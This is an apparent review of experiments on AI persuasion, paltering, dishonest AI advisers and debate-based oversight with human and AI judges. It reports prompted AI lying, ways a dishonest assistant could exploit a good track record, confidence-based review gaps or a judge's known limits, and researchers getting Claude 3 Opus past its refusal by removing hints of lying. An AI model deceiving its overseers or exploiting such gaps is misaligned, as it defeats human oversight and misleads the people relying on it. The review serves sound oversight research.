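Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) tested how far an AI can mislead people if it has to use true statements. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI, which argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

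When GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims that the automated fact-check rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.55 points. The remaining false claims may account for part of this increase.

The average also understates how persuasive the truthful arguments were. In about 15% of these conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

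Costello and colleagues call this misleading use of true statements *paltering*. It is hard to detect because each statement may pass a fact-check even when the overall picture is false. Facts also matter to the people being persuaded. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise.

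The accuracy requirement did favor the truth, however. Under that rule, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, more than twice as much as it raised belief when it argued for one. Without the rule, the two effects were about equal. In conversations where the AI would argue either side, the truth's advantage was about three points. Requiring genuine quotations could likewise reduce the effect of lying without eliminating it.

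### Lies that people never see

If people check only the cases where an assistant seems uncertain, a dishonest assistant might get false answers accepted without having to mislead a reviewer. The DeepMind system measured confidence by how often runs of the same model agreed. A model that had learned to give the same false verdict every time would have a confidence of 1.0, and the system would accept its answer without showing the sentence to anyone.

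The AI made about 236 honest errors in the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people, so even perfect judges could have caught no more than 47% of its errors. The combined system was still more accurate than the AI alone, because on those 280 sentences the majority judgment of participants who saw the quotations was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

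People would have some chance of catching such lies if they checked a random sample of the high-confidence sentences. But the AI was right on about 92% of those sentences, more often than the participants were, so most disagreements would come from the participants' mistakes. The sample would have to go to more reliable reviewers, such as the trained fact-checkers who supplied the study's reference labels.

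## Experiments with an assistant told to argue for a falsehood

An assistant that wants a false answer accepted can do more than pick misleading evidence. It can answer doubts, change its argument and flatter the judge. To study this, researchers tell a language model which answer to argue for and let it talk with people who don't know whether that answer is true. Because the researchers decide when the model lies, they can count how often people accept true and false answers, which gives the catch rate and the truth advantage directly. (Debate researchers use the same design as a comparison and call it random consultancy.)

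Jones and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forward. The questions were hard enough that participants got only about half right, no better than guessing.

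Participants then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five of the questions with an assistant, and answered those questions again. The researchers had told the assistant to win agreement with its assigned answer, to build rapport, and to lie if that helped. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched answers.

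### Track records with and without feedback

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the assistant changed their minds 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 undergraduates who never learned the right answers. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's track record made no difference.

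These rates are high partly because participants were only weakly committed to their first answers. Jones and colleagues estimated from participants' stated confidence that about 40% of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, was a harder test for the assistant. Each participant's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table shows how many gave up their right answer.

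| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, participants caught 79% of the lies from an assistant that had always been wrong, but 33% of those from one that had always been right. Without feedback, the difference in detection rates was not significant.

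A dishonest assistant could exploit this by earning a good record first. The 67% is the success rate of an assistant that told the truth four times, had feedback confirm it, and then lied about something the person was almost sure of. Without feedback, the same lie worked 38% of the time. So feedback protected people from an assistant that always lied, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that lied only once.

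Participants who got no feedback had little chance of telling a good assistant from a bad one. They had earlier given confident answers to the first four questions, two of them right and two wrong. Whether the assistant was always right or always wrong, it agreed with two of these answers and contradicted the other two, so participants could judge it only by its arguments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have removed a clue that people normally have.

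People may learn more when their own knowledge is more reliable. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Many of the questions were easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong".

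Even without feedback, participants' acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not fall significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because knowing some of the answers served as a form of feedback. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they accepted 60.5% of its later suggestions, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

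### Why confidence mattered

In the fifth conversations of the first experiment, the assistant changed participants' minds 76% of the time when its answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that was not significant. But in the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the assistant had any track record, the rates were 84% for true answers and 57% for false ones.

The difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Participants were very confident about the questions in the first conversations and unsure about those in the last. Jones and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments, using 677 AI conversations in which the assistant's record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. The assistant succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Their statistical model estimates this gap at about one percentage point for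 people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

Confidence made people harder to persuade, mainly when their first answer was right. By the model's estimates, the assistant talked people out of a right answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident and 60% when they were 90% confident. For people whose first answer was wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. People who are confident and right may be more likely than unsure people to know a fact that contradicts the assistant's argument.

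Some falsehoods are harder to defend than others. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9. When the assistant had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. On another question, the truth was harder to defend than the falsehood, because participants resisted the idea that the repeating decimal 0.999... equals 1.

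Conversation made the assistant somewhat more persuasive when its answer was false and much more persuasive when it was true, at least on questions people felt confident about. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, participants who got no feedback switched to a true answer 81% of the time after a conversation and 25% of the time after seeing only a hint. For false answers, the rates were 48% and 32%.

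Written explanations that people cannot question may not have the same effect. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia statements. An AI system then told them whether each statement was true or false, and about half of the participants also saw an explanation. GPT-3's deceptive explanations were more persuasive than its honest ones. Participants found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. The researchers had selected explanations for their quality, so the result applies to deceptive explanations of fairly good quality.

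The role of confidence is a problem for oversight because people mostly want help with questions they are unsure about. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate to begin with but no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

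The gap of 10 points (81% compared with 71%) also overstates what the assistant would gain from honesty over all questions, because it covers only those where the assistant disagrees with the judge's first answer. Suppose half of a judge's first answers are right, and the judge always keeps an answer that the assistant agrees with. The judge then accepts 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.81 = 90.5% of true answers and 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.71 = 85.5% of false ones, a difference of five points. Without penalties, the assistant would gain more by lying once an accepted lie was worth about 6% more than an accepted true answer.

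### Human advisers and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited 386 American adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Some participants acted as advisers and received the same instructions as the AI. All the judges received feedback, and their adviser had been right in either two or all four of the earlier conversations.

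Judges ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of AI conversations and 65% of human ones, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In the final conversations, where adviser and judge always disagreed, the results were:

| Adviser | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

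Judges caught 67% of the falsehoods from people and only 37% of those from the AI. The gap between true and false answers was statistically significant for human advisers and fell just short of significance for the AI. The experiment was too small to show that the two gaps differed.

Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a falsehood they did not believe. They succeeded 26% of the time with false answers they had rejected in the initial quiz, compared with 43% for false answers they had given in that quiz. The AI's false answers were all assigned, so no matching comparison exists for it.

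A good track record helped the AI but not the human advisers. After four right answers, the AI changed the judge's mind 90% of the time, compared with 55% after two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. One reason may be that human advisers often gave bad explanations for right answers. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations. GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

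Human advisers in that experiment may have had little reason to try hard. Liu and colleagues paid their advisers for succeeding and their quiz takers for right answers. Their study of 1,242 people also included a group who took the quiz alone, so they could measure uplift as well as the truth advantage. A follow-up study tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions.

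| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was better than the paid persuaders at both tasks, but its lead was larger when it lied. Quiz takers chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when it was supposed to help them and 45.7% when it was supposed to mislead them. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. The truth advantage was therefore about 43 points for Claude and 50 for people. (Some questions were about future events, for which Claude had to rely on its own best guess, so these figures don't exactly match the accuracy figures.)

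Most of that advantage came from what the quiz takers already knew. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a gap of 40 points. Claude raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's first answers were right only half the time, so prior knowledge could not produce such a gap.

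The quiz also shows that a substantial truth advantage can occur in practice without uplift. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, so quiz takers averaged about 69% accuracy with it, slightly below the 70.2% they averaged alone. An assistant rewarded only for getting its answers accepted would still have done much better by telling the truth.

Claude's confident style may explain part of its success. Liu and colleagues found that it used more words such as "completely" and "definitely" than human persuaders, and that persuaders who used such words more often were more successful. The analysis was exploratory, and those words may just accompany other features of a persuasive message.

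### Telling a mistake from a lie

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, all three groups of participants, including the one whose assistant had always been wrong, thought error and deliberate misleading were about equally likely. On the seven-point scale, the two ratings were 4.3 and 4.2 for the assistant that had been right four times, and both were 4.9 for the one that had been right twice.

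Adults in the fourth experiment were only slightly better at telling the two apart. They rated the AI with the mixed record 4.3 for error and 4.8 for deliberate misleading, and human advisers with the same record 4.6 and 4.4.

One result suggests that people can sense deception. In the third experiment, participants who had conversations without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive than the always-right one, though they did not rate it as wrong more often. But they were no less likely to accept its final lie.

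The survey was a weak test of whether people can tell lies from mistakes. Participants answered separate questions about the two explanations, so they could reasonably consider both likely. None of the experiments included an assistant that made mistakes while trying to help. A direct test would have people sort honest mistakes from deliberate lies on the same questions.

Penalizing an assistant for honest mistakes as well as lies can still discourage lying, because a deliberate liar gives more false answers. But it also gives an honest assistant a reason to avoid hard questions, where judges may most need help.

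A designer could spare honest assistants by penalizing only those with unusually many errors, but an assistant that rarely lies would then be hard to catch. Suppose an honest assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and a dishonest one makes as many mistakes and also lies on another 3% of questions. In 100 checked answers, the dishonest assistant would have about 13 errors, but the honest one would have 13 or more about one time in five by chance.

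Economists have studied the same problem in financial markets. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) models insiders who make public announcements based on private information that is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders are sometimes wrong too, the public struggles to learn who is honest, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully exposed. An AI assistant's honest errors would similarly make it harder for people to tell when it is deliberately misleading them.

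### Differences between a prompted liar and a real one

A model that lies on instruction may be less effective than one that has learned to benefit from lying. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers gave up their position in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where they defended the truth. When adviser and participant disagreed, advisers that gave up changed the participant's mind 8% of the time, compared with 71% for those that did not. Without the conversations in which advisers gave up, the truth advantage in the pooled data shrinks and falls just short of statistical significance.

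Part of the apparent resistance to lies may therefore come from the model's failure to keep lying. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, kept lying in all 702 conversations. Models that learn deceptive habits in training might also be more persistent than GPT-4.5. The assistants in these experiments had to defend whatever falsehood they were assigned, while a real liar might be able to avoid the sourdough question.

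OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, but experiments with later models also found strong effects. Costello and colleagues had four models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, and allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows how far people's beliefs moved on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
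| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people the model was supposed to convince. This is evidence about whether the model will mislead people when asked, but not about how persuasive it would be if its training had led it to lie.

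Arguments for the truth can also produce more large changes in belief even when the average changes are similar. In an earlier experiment in the same series, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference was not significant. But arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor. Participants nonetheless rated the arguments in favor as stronger.

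The participants in all these experiments differ from people who might oversee AI systems. Most participants in the studies by Jones and colleagues were students, who earned nothing extra for a right answer, and neither they nor the quiz takers were allowed to look things up. Professional reviewers could use reference works, but they would also face questions on which the AI system has far more knowledge than they do and nobody can give them prompt feedback.

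The experiments by Jones and colleagues also had no group that answered the same questions twice without an assistant. Participants' accuracy fell from 51% to 47% in the fifth conversations of the first experiment, but some people would have changed their answers on a second look anyway. Such changes are especially misleading here because the researchers chose questions according to whether each participant's first answer was right. The experiments can therefore show how true and false arguments differed in success, but not how much the assistant helped or harmed accuracy.

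A correction can undo a successful lie. In the experiment with the altered GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut the false claims immediately after the first conversation. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and a judge facing a real liar would have to find that out some other way.

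## Debate against a single adviser, with human judges

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out lies that a judge with a single adviser would have to find alone. To measure how much the opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with random consultancy, in which one adviser is equally likely to argue for the true or the false answer.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They designed random consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person judges the output of one system that may know more than they do, but the consultant has to defend the false answer half the time. This gave the researchers many falsehoods to study and made the comparison with debate fair, because a judge who learns nothing scores 50% under either procedure.

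### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the two earliest experiments with human judges, one with a single round of arguments and one with two. Both used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same set but let the debates run longer. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges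 could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. A consultant working alone had twice the space, so judges could see as much argument per round as in a debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun and the participants changed over that time.

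Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. About half the consultants were dishonest and judges were right 74% of the time overall, so judges must have accepted about 88% of true answers. With no opponent to challenge the consultant, judges were therefore about 48 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In consultancies, they were right more often when the consultant was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can detect a clumsy lie, but may still doubt an honest consultant even when they find no lie. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated itself.

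Akbir Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with model debaters in 2024, again with a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them produce several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

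### Code that the judge could see but not understand

Hiding a story from the judges gives debaters an advantage only until the judges read it. A future AI system might instead understand things that people could not follow even with all the relevant information. Researchers at New York University tried to recreate that situation with computer code. They asked judges with no programming experience which of two outputs a short program would produce. The judges could see the whole program and search the web.

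The researchers ran two small pilots, each with five judges, 10 debates and 10 consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. One question concerned a program that counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I". An adviser assigned to defend the wrong answer, 1, for the text "Hello world" appealed to the program's "metaphorical" logic, and the judge recognized that the argument was unsound. On another question, a judge worked out the program's output step by step.

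The second pilot used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a falsified record of the program running. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, such as stating that 14 is less than 5, and the honest side made mistakes too. One unsure judge believed an adviser because it gave the same evidence no matter how the judge asked, but a dishonest adviser could do that just as easily.

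The researchers then dropped the project in that form, but they did not count it as evidence against debate. Debate is supposed to make people less likely to be fooled by a liar. If people easily catch the liar without an opponent, adding one can't help much.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues rarely started with an opinion, because the questions were about science fiction stories they didn't know. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. People who oversee AI systems will often already have views, and an adviser could exploit those views.

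Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Judges gave a first answer, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and answered again. The advisers could cite reliable sources and misinformation, and were told to put winning above honesty.

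Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not significant. When a lone adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, mainstream judges changed their answer 61% of the time and skeptics 39% of the time.

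Rahman and colleagues also report how judges answered when the single adviser was right and when it was wrong. With the subgroups combined, judges accepted 84% of true answers and 63% of false ones, a gap of 21 points. Before any advice, their first answers had already matched the adviser's assigned answer 62% of the time when it was true and 39% when it was false, a gap of 23 points. The adviser therefore raised acceptance of true and false answers by almost the same amount, 22 and 24 points, so the whole gap in acceptance came from what judges already believed.

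However, selection and practice could explain part of the 10-point gap. The researchers ran the consultancies first, which gave the judges practice, and then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, but careful people may learn more from an argument. The final version of the study adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

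Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant judge only once. Their experiments with 507 people covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life". About half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic, and the rest with a false one. A participant with a false belief might think that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and then have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only funded early research. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and single advisers.

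Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although judges became more confident. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group's first answers were worse than guessing, perhaps partly through bad luck that a second answer would have corrected anyway. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, the gain was about 10 points, using group sizes inferred from the percentages. The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Final accuracy was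 9 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but with about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

| Study | Debaters | Before or without help | Random consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
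| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19) | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a training procedure would probably use AI models for most judgments. The evidence on whether debate helps AI judges is inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with every kind of AI judge they tried, by as much as 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

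Carro and colleagues found no such advantage with Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, but only the drop after consultancies was statistically significant. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from the debates. A model that is right 85% of the time also has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. That does not explain Gemma's collapse. Carro and colleagues suggest that the small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments.

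### Panels

When Carro and colleagues sorted their human judges into groups and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when the judges discussed the debate with each other (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. The researchers formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Outnumbered judges who had the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 17.7%. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

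Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Each judge in these panels also had a different invented background, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

### The trouble with random consultancy

Debate's lead over random consultancy is hard to interpret because the single adviser is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to that adviser scores 50%, however much the adviser knows. In a debate, every judge hears the case for the right answer, so debate's higher accuracy may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

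In *open consultancy*, a single adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the adviser. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, that judge does better than any human debate result in the table. To do better than open consultancy, debate has to provide more than the adviser's own knowledge. It is also at a disadvantage because it always presents a case for a false answer, which a good adviser would rarely choose to defend.

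The accuracy formula can be used to estimate how often a single adviser would have to be right to match debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. If those rates had held with a consultant who chose the right answer 86% of the time, judges would have scored 84%, the same as in the debates. In the COVID-19 study, the adviser would have had to be right only 70% of the time. The true thresholds might be lower, because judges would presumably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

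None of the human-judge experiments above included open consultancy, although a separate experiment with researchers as judges did. *When does debate help a weak judge* compared cooperative debates with open consultancy. In an online discussion of the study, one commenter agreed that open consultancy was in some ways the more realistic baseline, but argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test adversarial conditions.

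Comparing debate with open consultancy shows whether debate makes judges more accurate than asking a good adviser. Random consultancy usually contains many more lies, so it is the better test of how judges would treat a dishonest adviser.

Open consultancy could also compete with debate as a way to make assistants honest. The forum post *Open consultancy* illustrates this with a judge who understands only Spanish and an expert who answers questions about texts in various languages. The judge recognizes the right answer when the expert can quote Spanish text, but can only guess otherwise. The expert doesn't know that language makes the difference.

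If one text in ten is in Spanish, debate gives the right verdict on that tenth and on half of the rest, or 55% in total. But an expert trained to convince this judge would learn to argue for the right answer every time, because only the truth ever wins extra approval. People could then accept all of its answers and always be right. A small advantage for the truth in training could produce a very accurate assistant, even though the judge learned little from each conversation.

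The example works only if the expert doesn't know which languages the judge reads. An expert who discovered that the judge reads only Spanish could lie about texts in other languages without losing any approval. Training can also reinforce an adviser's honest mistakes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied weak AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and warn that using such judges to train a consultant risks amplifying its incorrect behavior.

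### Where debate's gains could come from

An opponent might help a judge by revealing information the judge lacks, by exposing flaws in arguments the judge can already see, or by making it harder for even a skilled liar to win. Any of these would raise accuracy, but the last matters most for honesty, because a gain that depends on the liar being clumsy may disappear as training makes the liar more skilled.

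In the experiments with hidden stories, much of debate's advantage probably came from revealing information to the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where judges were wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies, so who chose the evidence mattered more than how much of it they saw.

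When the debaters have no private information, the benefit is less reliable. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that debate then does not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone. Carro and colleagues report that it found debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All of these judges were AI models.

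In the two studies of judges with opinions, the debaters knew more than the human judges even though no particular text was hidden. GPT-4o had a collection of sources for each COVID-19 claim, and Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew many facts about supersonic aircraft that participants did not. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack and less when it has to change an existing belief. That would explain why people gained more than most of the AI judges.

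*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a comparison called *double consultancy*, which can isolate the effect of rebuttal. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser has seen the other's case. Since the judge hears both sides in double consultancy and in debate, any advantage for debate comes from the replies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of the challenges that people's existing beliefs pose for oversight, reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried.

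None of the human-judge experiments in the table compared debate with double consultancy. The fact-checking experiments that showed people explanations for both sides resembled double consultancy, but they included no true debate. The code pilots could have shown whether rebuttal helps when nothing is hidden, but the models could not lie competently.

If debate makes lies harder to defend than the truth, judges should become more accurate as both debaters become more skilled, because the honest debater gains more from skill. Khan and colleagues found this pattern when they made their debaters more persuasive. Their result is the most direct evidence among these experiments that debate puts liars at a disadvantage, although the debaters were arguing about a text hidden from the judges and may have become better at choosing what to quote.

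Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with skilled people. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% compared with 78%), but less accurate with a single human adviser than with a single GPT-4 adviser (74% compared with 80%). But people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it unusually bad at lying as a single adviser.

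The mistakes in human debates suggest that the honest side could have done better. In 46% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. More skilled dishonest debaters would also make fewer mistakes, so these figures don't show which side would gain more from practice.

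### Assigned sides and equal opponents

In all these debates, the researchers made sure that one debater defended the true answer and the other a false one, so the judge's accuracy is also the rate at which the true answer wins. In actual use, both AI systems might be wrong in the same way, or the right answer might not be among those debated. The systems might also do better by cooperating against the judge than by exposing each other.

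Assigning sides also prevents a dishonest debater from choosing which questions to lie about. Carro and colleagues point out that fixed assignments measure debate's average performance, which may be much better than its performance on the questions a dishonest system would pick.

The main comparisons also paired debaters of similar ability, usually two copies of the same model. Developers might instead have to use an older, weaker model to challenge a new one they do not trust. In tests with AI judges, Rahman and colleagues found that debate was less vulnerable than consultancy to a misleading adviser, but the result still depended on how strong the debaters were and who spoke first. No human-judge experiment in the table varied the gap in ability between the two sides.

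The debaters in these human-judge experiments also were not trained over many rounds to find the lies that work best. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up on one too easily. The judges' 84% accuracy may therefore partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest side. They conclude that testing this would require AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win.

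## Measuring what an assistant gains by telling the truth

Most of the debate experiments above report how accurate the judge was. Sudhir and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. Their main example is OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever answer the assistant chooses. This judge is highly accurate when the model is mostly truthful, but it provides no oversight. If the model began to lie on every question, the judge's accuracy would fall to zero, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier scores.

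When the assistant has read a text that the judge can't see, almost any method that passes on some of the text will raise the judge's accuracy, even if it would pass on lies just as well. Comparing accuracy with and without help therefore doesn't measure what the assistant gains by telling the truth. Sudhir and colleagues see no obvious way to adjust for how much information each method gives the judge.

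### One question, two conversations

Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two conversations about the same question. In one, the assistant argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other, the assistant argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer.

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

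If an assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives its answer, its gain from telling the truth is its reward for a truthful answer minus its reward for a lie. In an example from Sudhir and colleagues, the judge gives a truthful assistant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying assistant's answer 0.6, so the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations.

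Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the agent score difference is zero however accurate the judge is. The measure also distinguishes between the two judges in the earlier example, who both scored 88.5% with the same assistant. If we use their acceptance rates as the probabilities, the agent score difference is 0.31 for the trusting judge and 1.28 for the careful judge.

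A score of zero means the reward favors neither answer, so any other preference the assistant has can determine its answer. The forum post *Open consultancy* describes this case. If the true and false answers are equally convincing, an expert who chooses its own side will give the wrong answer whenever it wants to.

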